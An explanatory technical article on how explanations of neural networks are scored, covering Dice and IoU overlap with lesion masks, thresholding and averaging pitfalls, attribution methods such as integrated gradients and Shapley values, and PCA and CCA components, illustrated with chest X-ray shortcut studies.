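# Scoring explanations of AI models with Dice overlap, attribution values, and PCA and CCA components

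## What is being scored, and what a good score could mean

Interpretability, also called explainable AI, is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. It usually studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set by training rather than by hand. Researchers produce explanations, which are claims about what in the input or inside the model produces an output, and often use a number to indicate an explanation's quality. The number may be the overlap between a highlighted region and one that a doctor outlined, the size of the value that a method assigns to a pixel or a word, or the share of variation that a few directions inside the network capture. These numbers measure different things, so an explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

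A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers inside the network for a particular input are its activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes an image classifier as ŷ = g(f(x)), where a feature extractor f turns the image x into activations and a classifier head g turns those into the prediction ŷ. A language model takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Anyone who has the model can read every activation, but it is hard to explain, in terms a person can follow, which activations matter and for what.

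### Four kinds of explanation

A heatmap explains a single output. An attribution method gives each pixel an attribution value, a signed number for that pixel's contribution to the output, and the heatmap shows these values as colours over the image. If a classifier has labelled a chest X-ray "pneumonia", the heatmap might be bright over a cloudy patch in one lung. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that the model's decision depended more on some parts of the input than on others. This is why it makes sense to test heatmaps. The claim covers only which inputs matter, not how the network uses them.

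A neuron label is a short text description of what a neuron responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Manipulating this neuron moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The label "blue" therefore describes both what activates the neuron and how the neuron affects the output, and a score based only on activity tests only the first. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so no short label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) scores a label with a function that takes the network, a set of test inputs and the label's text, and returns one number. Researchers have not agreed on which function to use, and they often give no theoretical justification for their choice.

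A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out a given behaviour. The standard example is continuing repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do this together. The earlier head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, the later head finds that position and retrieves C. Barez and colleagues report that this pair is sufficient for the behaviour in the small model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

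Components are directions in activation space, and the explanation consists of these directions and an interpretation of what they represent. The practice goes back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of a small language network. More recently, in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play up to 275 characters, averaged each model's activations over its responses in each role, and ran PCA on the averages. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance. The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and Lu and colleagues interpreted it as closeness to the model's default assistant persona. The 70% figure doesn't support that interpretation, because it would be the same whatever they called the component.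 They tested the interpretation separately by adding a direction closely aligned with the component to the activations. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other characters fully.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other, and medical imaging is the clearest example.

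DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying the design of several published systems. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 radiographs, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. For example, the laterality marker, which shows left from right on an X-ray, had a different style in each source. Heatmaps of the classifier were often bright on these markers.

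The heatmap method could have highlighted the markers by mistake, so DeGrave and colleagues tested their effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The kind of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other kind lowered them. Swapping markers changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The classifier lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

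Now simplify the case, and suppose that a classifier relies on the marker alone. A heatmap that is bright on the marker is faithful and implausible: it is correct about the model, and a radiologist would take it for a mistake. A heatmap that is bright on the lesion is plausible and unfaithful. The radiologist would approve of it, and might go on to trust the classifier in a hospital with different markers. (The real classifier was a mixture. Its heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs too, and DeGrave and colleagues attribute a minority of its performance to genuine signs of disease.)

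Looking more closely at a heatmap does not reveal whether the model or the explanation method is flawed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes four possibilities. An odd heatmap can come from a flawed model and a sound explanation method, or from a sound model and a flawed method. A sensible-looking heatmap can come from a sound model and a sound method, or from flaws in both. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion only when both the model and the method are sound.

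It also matters which model and which output a heatmap explains. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) published heatmaps that highlight a metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray. The heatmaps explain a network trained to identify the hospital, so they don't show what a pneumonia detector uses. Zech and colleagues give other evidence that a pneumonia detector could benefit from the same information. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of images from one hospital system and 1.2% from another, and ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one).

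A more recent study shows that a model's attention to a marker need not mean that the model relies on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head in an image model that concentrated on the corner of the picture, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose in those images and hardly changed in the others. They then switched the head off in a version of the model fine-tuned for diagnosis. The predicted label changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. When they also switched off two other heads, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no sign that the effect was specific to the images where the head had concentrated on the corner.

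Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information about the text is spread over more heads than they found. They may be right, but the results fit equally well with a diagnosis that does not depend on the text at all, because the painting experiment recorded where the head attended and not what the classifier predicted. Nobody has yet shown that a map of this head's attention, though faithful to the head, is also faithful to the diagnosis.

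### Three families of number

Overlap scores such as Dice compare an explanation with a reference. For example, they can compare the bright part of a heatmap with the lesion a radiologist outlined, or the inputs that activate a neuron with the inputs that fit its label. The size of an attribution value represents how much a feature influences the model's output, so the way to test it is to change the feature and compare the value with the resulting change in output. Component scores compare a PCA component with the variation in the activations, or a canonical correlation analysis (CCA) component with a second representation.

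CCA compares two representations, where a representation is the whole table of activations that a layer produces over a set of examples. The representations can come from two layers or two networks, and CCA finds the combinations of neurons in one that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. It scores the claim that the two representations correspond. It can't score a heatmap, because the calculation doesn't consider any individual pixel or prediction. Two X-ray classifiers might show high canonical correlations because both carry information about the corner marker, but this wouldn't establish whether either classifier uses the marker for its diagnosis.

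The same caution applies to explained variance. When Zech and colleagues ran PCA on their network's activations, the hospital system was a larger source of variation than pneumonia. Anyone who assumed that the leading component represented disease would have been looking at the hospital system instead. Explained variance also depends on which activations are included. Lu and colleagues needed few persona components to explain much of the variance in the role averages, but those components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the models' responses to ordinary chat messages.

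For a classifier that relies on the corner marker, a faithful heatmap may barely overlap the lesion, the marker's pixels may have large attribution values, and the leading component may follow the hospital. These results are consistent with each other. To interpret any of these scores, a reader needs to know for which task a high value is evidence that the explanation is good.

Whether an explanation is good can depend on its task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see these highlights learn when to believe the model and do better at their work. The system is good for helping people decide when to accept an answer, but worthless as an account of which words the model relied on, because it chooses the highlights at random.

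### Why there is no complete answer key

For a network trained on natural data, there is no complete record of what the model relies on, so we cannot settle which score is best by comparing each explanation with the truth. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that such a record would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is meant to supply. Human experts cannot provide the record either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, and that labels from people bring in their view of what the model *should* do, which moves the test towards plausibility.

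Part of the trouble is that "ground truth" has two meanings. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. In the X-ray case the lesion is the truth in the former sense and the marker in the latter. Radiologists can draw the lesion. Finding what influences the prediction takes an intervention, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of an input part S as

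importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S),

the model's output on the full input minus its output once S is gone.

On natural images, "without S" has no obvious meaning, because something has to fill the removed area. Muhumuza and Kalenzi ran into this problem when they first covered the stamped text with a flat grey patch. The head's attention to the lungs rose 7.8-fold, but its attention to the corner also rose, because the grey patch had sharp edges of its own. When they used the tissue texture instead, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images and attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.34 on average.

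Subtraction has another weakness, which better filling does not fix. If an X-ray has two markers and either is enough for a positive prediction, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Both markers therefore get an importance of zero, even though removing them together reverses the prediction.

Explanations of a network lack a ground truth even though every weight can be inspected, because a full list of the network's arithmetic is no use as an explanation and shorter descriptions are not unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a more abstract model whose output stays within a fixed error of the circuit's output on the task. By that definition, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, and anything simpler depends on the level of detail the researcher picks. *Everything, Everywhere,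 All at Once* (2025) shows that several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour with zero error, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Several different algorithms also matched the network's internal computation perfectly when tested by intervention.

Researchers therefore work with proxies. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, which they sorted into 41 groups. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions drawn from them about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, and nearly every explanation would fail a yes-or-no test.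 They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but not for question answering.

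## What Dice and other overlap scores compute

An overlap score takes two sets and returns a number for how far they coincide. For a heatmap, the sets are usually H, the highlighted pixels, and a reference mask M, such as the pixels of an outlined lesion. The best-known overlap score comes from ecology. Lee Raymond Dice proposed it in 1945 as a measure of how often two species occur together, and the botanist Thorvald Sørensen arrived at it independently in 1948. If |H| is the number of pixels in H, and |H ∩ M| is the number that H and M share, then

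Dice = 2 |H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|).

Dice is 0 when the two sets share no elements and 1 when they are identical. Researchers also use the same formula, usually called F1, to score neuron labels, comparing sets of inputs instead of sets of pixels.

Three related scores divide the shared part by different denominators. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides it by |H ∪ M|, the number of pixels in either set. Precision divides it by |H|, which gives the proportion of the highlighted area that lies in the lesion. Recall divides it by |M|, which gives the proportion of the lesion that the heatmap highlights.

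Suppose a heatmap highlights 200 pixels, the lesion has 100, and they share 80. Dice is 160/300 = 0.53. The union contains 200 + 100 − 80 = 220 pixels, so IoU is 80/220 = 0.36. Precision is 80/200 = 0.40 and recall is 80/100 = 0.80. Dice is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53, which is the usual definition of F1. A reader can't tell from the Dice score alone that the heatmap covers most of the lesion and also 120 pixels of healthy tissue.

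None of these scores depends on the number of pixels outside both sets. That makes them more useful than pixel accuracy, the proportion of pixels on which H and M agree. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the heatmap above has a pixel accuracy of 98.6%, while a heatmap that highlights nothing has 99%.

The choice of denominator can change which system scores higher. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier that recognises visual attributes, such as horns, and predicts the object from them. They compared its attribute heatmaps with those of an earlier system, CSS. CSS scored higher on IoU (17.1% against 16.2%) and Dice (25.8% against 24.4%), but SL-CBM scored higher on Compact IoU (44.6% against 39.3%), which divides the overlap by the highlighted area and is therefore the same as precision. Zhang and colleagues introduced Compact IoU because large highlighted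 regions can inflate the other scores. Precision can instead reward regions that are too small, since a heatmap can score 1 by highlighting a single correct pixel. All these figures are also weighted by classification accuracy, so they do not measure overlap alone.

### Dice, IoU and their averages

Adding |H| and |M| counts the shared pixels twice, so |H| + |M| = |H ∪ M| + |H ∩ M|. Putting this into the definition of Dice and dividing top and bottom by |H ∪ M| gives

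Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), and in the other direction IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

The two scores rise and fall together, so they always rank methods in the same order on a single image. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) advise against combining them in a ranking because the second score adds no information. They report that the organizers of three of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions had unknowingly ranked entrants using two versions of the same score.

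Dice and IoU can disagree about which method is better once researchers average over images. For example, if method A has Dice scores of 1.0 and 0.2 on two images and method B has 0.62 on both, B has the higher mean Dice, 0.62 to 0.60. Converted to IoU, A's scores become 1.0 and 0.11 and B's become 0.45 and 0.45, so A has the higher mean, 0.56 to 0.45. The conversion leaves a perfect score unchanged and lowers middling scores the most. Compared with mean Dice, mean IoU therefore favors methods that are excellent on some images and poor on others over methods with steady scores. If the two means disagree, researchers should look at the spread of scores across images.

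For the same reason, readers cannot convert a published mean IoU into a mean Dice. The formula would turn CSS's mean IoU of 17.1% into a Dice of 29.2%, but Zhang and colleagues measured a mean Dice of 25.8%.

A dataset's Dice score also depends on how it is combined across images. Reinke and colleagues point out that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, by default pooled the pixels of all images and computed one Dice score for the whole dataset. Suppose one image has a lesion of 10,000 pixels, and the heatmap highlights 10,000 pixels, 9,000 of them inside the lesion. A second image has a lesion of 100 pixels, and the heatmap highlights 100 pixels, all outside the lesion. The pooled Dice is 0.89, while the mean of the two images' scores is 0.45. Averaging per image can also mislead when some patients contribute many more images than others, because a method that does well on one patient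 with many images then looks good overall. Averaging within each patient first avoids this.

### Turning a heatmap into a mask

A heatmap has a value at every pixel, but Dice compares sets of pixels. To compute it, you have to choose a threshold and count only the pixels above it as highlighted, so the score depends on both the heatmap and the threshold. The table shows one imaginary heatmap at progressively lower thresholds, with a fixed lesion of 100 pixels.

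| Pixels highlighted | Of these, in the lesion | Precision | Recall | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 95 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The Dice score falls by more than half between the second row and the last, although the heatmap is the same. Dice scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule set the threshold, and the common rules behave differently.

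The simplest rule sets the threshold for the mask at a fixed fraction of the maximum, such as half the brightest value. Because the maximum comes from one pixel, a single unusually high value can shrink the mask to almost nothing. A percentile rule, such as keeping the top 5% of pixels, avoids this but highlights the same share of every image. If the lesion covers 1% of the image, the Dice score under a 5% rule can't exceed 2 × 1 / (5 + 1) = 0.33, even when the mask contains the whole lesion.

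Otsu's method sets a separate threshold for each heatmap, dividing its pixels into a bright group and a dark group so that the variance between the groups is as large as possible. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Winsor-CAM* because a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 relies on an assumption about how heatmap values are distributed, which may be false. But Otsu's method will divide almost any heatmap in two, even one that is nearly flat and has no real bright region.

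Another option is to highlight exactly as many pixels as the reference mask contains, as in the second row of the table. Precision, recall and Dice are then equal. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule so that the score would reflect where the highlighted points are and not how many there are. The rule compares methods fairly, but it takes the number of pixels from the reference mask, which a doctor reading a new patient's heatmap does not have.

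Finally, researchers can try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest Dice. If they do this on the test images, the score is too high because they have used the correct answers to choose the threshold. The inflation is worst when they choose a threshold separately for each image. The lowest threshold highlights the whole image, which gives a Dice of 2p/(1 + p) for a lesion that covers a fraction p of the image. If the lesion covers 30% of the image, every heatmap therefore scores at least 0.46, even random noise. Choosing a single threshold for the whole test set inflates the score less, because it has to suit all the images, but it still favors methods with more settings to try. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on separate images and keeping it fixed.

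Results from Wall and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be, though for a setting other than the threshold. Their method combines heatmaps from many layers of a network, and the setting limits how far the most influential layers can dominate. They tried 11 values on every test photograph and kept the one with the highest IoU for that photograph. This was meant to simulate an expert adjusting the heatmap by hand, though a real expert would not have the reference mask. On correctly classified photographs the mean IoU was 0.468. Grad-CAM, a standard method that usually draws its heatmap from the last convolutional layer alone and had no setting to adjust, scored 0.390. With one value for all photographs, their method's best mean was 0.445. If these averages cover the same photographs, choosing the value image by image accounts for nearly a third of the lead over Grad-CAM.

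### Size and chance

If a square of n by n pixels is shifted sideways by one pixel, it still shares n(n − 1) of its n² pixels with the original, so its Dice with the original is 1 − 1/n. Dice is therefore 0.67 for a 3 by 3 square and 0.97 for a 30 by 30 square. IoU is lower, at 0.50 for the small square and 0.94 for the large one. Reinke and colleagues list this among the main pitfalls of overlap scores, because a difference of one pixel hardly affects the score of a large structure but can greatly change the score of a small one.

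Heatmaps are especially likely to score low on small targets, because many of them are coarse. The last layer that Grad-CAM uses often has only 7 by 7 positions. Software then enlarges this grid to fit an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position covers a block 32 pixels wide. If a highlighted square 30 pixels wide sits half a block to one side of a lesion of the same size and shape, the Dice is 0.47. Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they explained a classifier of voltage disturbances by occlusion, which slides a blank window along the electrical signal and records how far the output changes at each position. Their window was 60 samples long, and the mean IoU was only 0.02 on notches, which are very brief disturbances. A small target may therefore get a low score because the heatmap is coarse, even when the model relied on the right place.

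*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a companion work that recommends scores for particular tasks, advises treating very small structures as a detection problem. The score then measures whether the method found the lesion, not how well it traced the outline. If the reference outlines of small structures are also unreliable, *Metrics reloaded* recommends adding a score based on the distance between boundaries.

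Dice is computed over pixels, not lesions, so it can mislead when an image has several lesions. Reinke and colleagues show an example in which an algorithm that finds only one of three structures has a higher Dice score than one that finds all three. This happens easily when one lesion is much larger than the others. They also show that two predictions with very different boundaries can have the same Dice score, because the formula uses the number of wrong pixels but not their positions.

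Large targets cause the opposite trouble, because a heatmap can overlap them by accident. Let the lesion cover a fraction p of an image with N pixels, and let a heatmap highlight a fraction q at random. On average they share pqN pixels, so the expected Dice is

2pqN / (pN + qN) = 2pq / (p + q).

In the worked example, if the image has 10,000 pixels, then p is 0.01, q is 0.02 and the chance level is 0.013. The heatmap's Dice of 0.53 is about 40 times that. If the image has only 400 pixels, then p is 0.25, q is 0.5 and the chance level is 0.33, so the same Dice of 0.53 is much weaker evidence that the heatmap is informative. The chance level also rises with q, so a method with no information scores better by highlighting more pixels. Even this baseline is lenient for many datasets. If lesions tend to lie near the middle of the image, a fixed blob there will beat random pixels without using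 the model.

Chen and colleagues used simulated signals, so they knew exactly where each disturbance was. In eight of the 15 types, the disturbance occupied nearly the whole signal, and almost every method had an IoU of about 0.997. So did a map of the variance between the heatmaps of five separately trained networks, which shows where the networks disagree and doesn't measure relevance. Compared with using a single network, averaging the heatmaps of the five networks raised the mean IoU from 0.651 to 0.671 over all 15 types, and from 0.257 to 0.299 over the seven types where the score could distinguish between methods. Including the other eight types cut the measured improvement by about half and made both methods look far better than they were.

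When the reference is empty, there is no overlap to measure. For an X-ray with no lesion, Dice is 0 if the heatmap highlights any pixel and 0/0 if it highlights none. Chen and colleagues left undisturbed signals out of their scores for this reason. An average Dice over diseased patients therefore doesn't measure how good the heatmaps are when the classifier predicts "healthy".

### Scores that keep the heatmap's values

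A segmentation algorithm should reproduce the outline of a lesion, whereas a heatmap should show what the model relied on, which may be only part of the lesion. If a classifier recognises a tumour by its ragged edge, and the edge makes up a fifth of the tumour's pixels, a heatmap that highlights exactly the edge has a precision of 1 but a Dice of only 2 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33. Several other scores don't require the heatmap to match the whole outline, and they can be computed without picking a threshold.

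The pointing game uses only the heatmap's brightest pixel and ignores the rest. It counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the reference mask, and the score is the proportion of images with a hit. Some versions allow a margin of a few pixels. A random pixel scores a hit with probability p, so large targets are again easy. Reinke and colleagues discuss a similar criterion for object detection, which checks whether a predicted point lies inside the mask. They warn that it ignores boundaries, volume and complex shapes, but they do not list small structures among its pitfalls.

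*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced two scores that use more of the heatmap. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the values inside the reference mask divided by the sum over the whole image:

mass accuracy = (sum of values in M) / (sum of all values).

Relevance rank accuracy is the proportion of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask covers a proportion p of the image, a map with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy of p, and a random ordering of the pixels has an expected rank accuracy of p.

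Rank accuracy is Dice computed with the size-matched threshold, so it equals the 0.70 in the second row of the table and ranks methods on any one image exactly as the IoU of Chen and colleagues would. Researchers don't have to choose a threshold, but the score still counts the brightest pixel and the K-th brightest equally. Of the scores in this section, only mass accuracy depends on how much larger one value is than another.

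That dependence can lower or raise a heatmap's score. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and a heatmap has the value 1 on every lesion pixel and 0.02 everywhere else. Its rank accuracy is perfect, but the background values add up to 198, so its mass accuracy is 100/298 = 0.34. A heatmap with a value of 900 on one lesion pixel, 1 on each of 100 pixels outside the lesion, and 0 elsewhere has a mass accuracy of 0.90 but a rank accuracy of 0.01.

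Real methods differ in the same way. On the seven harder types of disturbance, Chen and colleagues compared occlusion with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME had the higher mass accuracy (0.41 against 0.15), but occlusion had the higher IoU (0.30 against 0.22). They suggest that LIME can concentrate its values inside a disturbance without covering all of it. On these scores, LIME is better for checking whether most of the attribution falls in the right region, and occlusion is better for finding the extent of the disturbance.

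Mass accuracy works only if the values are not negative, because otherwise the sums are not meaningful proportions. Many attribution methods give negative values to pixels that count against the prediction. Chen and colleagues took absolute values, which makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it. Another choice is to set negative values to zero. If a heatmap has +1 on every pixel of a lesion and −1 on an equal area of clear lung, its mass accuracy is 0.5 with absolute values and 1.0 with negative values set to zero.

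A method may produce separate values for red, green and blue in a colour image, so the evaluator must also choose how to combine them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried ten ways of combining them into one non-negative map and reported the best result for each method on each score. It also chose among variants of the methods using the benchmark itself, without separate validation images. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods at their best, but a user who has no reference mask to guide these choices should expect somewhat lower scores.

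Even mass accuracy depends only on the relative sizes of a heatmap's values. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the heatmap's mass accuracy, rank accuracy or pointing game result, or its Dice score if the threshold is set relative to the heatmap's values. If a method assigns 0.3 to a pixel, we can't use an overlap score to test whether 0.3 is the right amount.

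## What the size of an attribution value means

Whether 0.3 is the right value for a pixel depends on how the attribution method defines its values. Three definitions are especially common, and a function with two inputs is enough to show how they differ:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2.

At the input (1, 1) the output is 3. The term x1 contributes 1 by itself, and the product contributes 2, but only when both inputs are present.

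### Three ways to compute a value

The gradient of f with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how people inspect linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. At (1, 1) the gradients are 1 + 2·x2 = 3 and 2·x1 = 2, so the attribution values are 3 and 2. They add up to 5, although the output is only 3, because the product term 2·x1·x2 is counted in full for both inputs.

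A gradient describes a function only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the output would be lower by 1 if x were 0.

They proposed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method needs a baseline b, an input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the gradient on the way:

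value of input i = (xi − bi) × average gradient for input i along the line.

The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). The rate for x1 is 1 + 2t, which averages 2, and the rate for x2 is 2t, which averages 1, so the attribution values are 2 and 1. For the function that goes flat, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. It averages 0.5, so the value is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

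Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here, the inputs are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is switched, taken over all possible orders. If x1 goes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and x2 then adds 2. If x2 goes first, it adds 0, and x1 then adds 3. The averages are again 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. SHAP, a popular family of methods, estimates these values without trying every order, since n inputs have n! orders.

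Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give the same input different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, min(x1, x2), evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). The Shapley values are one half each, because neither input can raise the output while the other stays at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these answers "somewhat subjective".

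### Completeness

Both methods satisfy completeness, which means that the values add up to the output minus the baseline output:

sum of values = f(x) − f(b).

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness as what gives a value's size and sign meaning. A value of 2 is a share of the change in output, measured in the output's own units. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. If it is, a reader can treat the values as shares of the output itself.

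Completeness fixes only the total, so the pairs (2, 1), (0, 3) and (100, −97) all satisfy it when the total is 3. Researchers narrow the choice with other axioms. An input that never affects the output should get zero. The values for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their separate values. Two networks that always produce the same output should have the same attribution values, even if they work differently inside. These axioms still allow any method that accumulates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Each order in the Shapley calculation is such a path, so the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 0) both satisfy the axioms, and so does their average, (2, 1).

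Even when attributions satisfy completeness, removing an input can lower the output by more than that input's attribution value. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, although x2's attribution value is 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 3, although x1's attribution value is 2. This happens because integrated gradients and Shapley values split the product term between the inputs, but setting either input to 0 removes the whole term.

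| Calculation at (1, 1) | Baseline | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Loss when one input is removed | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The top two rows match only because f changes linearly with each input when the other is held fixed. For the function that goes flat, gradient times input is 0, but removing the input lowers the output by 1.

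For a linear model with a baseline of zero, all these calculations agree. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the rule about irrelevant inputs equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder from the model's curvature. In the worked example, the remainder is −1 for each input. They also bound the remainder's size for methods that meet a continuity condition, but the bound grows with the number of inputs and may be very loose for an image. Where the model is nearly linear, agreement between these methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they all compute nearly the same thing.

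### The choice of baseline

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the values from 2 and 1 to 3 and 0, even though the model and the input stay the same. The value for x2 falls to 0 because x2 is now 1 in both the baseline and the input, so it can't account for any of the difference in output. With the baseline (1, 0), x2 accounts for all of the difference and its value is 2. The method and the baseline together determine what an attribution value measures, so a reader needs to know both to interpret it.

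On images, the baseline also determines which pixels can get a nonzero value. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) points out that integrated gradients always assigns zero to a pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero for every network. This matters for an X-ray in which the sign of disease is a dark area, such as the air around a collapsed lung.

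Most versions of SHAP replace the single baseline with a dataset. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes the main variants. Interventional SHAP averages the output over the values that the absent features take in the data, regardless of how they relate to the present features. If the data consist of (0, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers, the values in the worked example become 2.5 and 0.5, halfway between the results for the two baselines. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that match the present features. Suppose a model outputs x1, and x2 always equals x1, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the interventional values are 0.5 and 0, and the conditional values are 0.25 each. Conditional SHAP gives x2 a share because knowing x2 helps predict the output, although the model never uses it.

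Interventional SHAP can mislead because it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. The function's behaviour away from the ring cancels out the feature's effect in the averages. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with small averages, but this example shows that doing so can discard a feature the function depends on. The paper proves that the practice becomes sound if researchers first shuffle each column of the data independently and compute the values on the shuffled data.

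### Comparing sizes, and what rescaling destroys

Attribution values are in the units of the output, so their size depends on which output the researcher explains. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability. If the 3 in the worked example is a logit and a logistic function converts it, the probability is 0.95 at the input and 0.50 at the baseline. The Shapley values are then 0.34 and 0.11 for the probability, compared with 2 and 1 for the logit, and x1's value is about three times x2's rather than twice. Size can also differ between classifiers that make the same choices. If one classifier's logits are always ten times another's, both choose the same class for every image, but the first classifier's attribution values for the logits are ten times as large.

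Methods also use different scales. *AttributionLab* (2023) used tests in which the true value of a relevant feature was 1.0, and some methods returned values well above that. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) notes that many methods produce both positive and negative values, whereas Grad-CAM and its relatives produce only positive ones. It also notes that attention maps highlight inputs that matter in general, regardless of class. A value of 0.3 in an attention map therefore measures something different from a value of 0.3 from integrated gradients.

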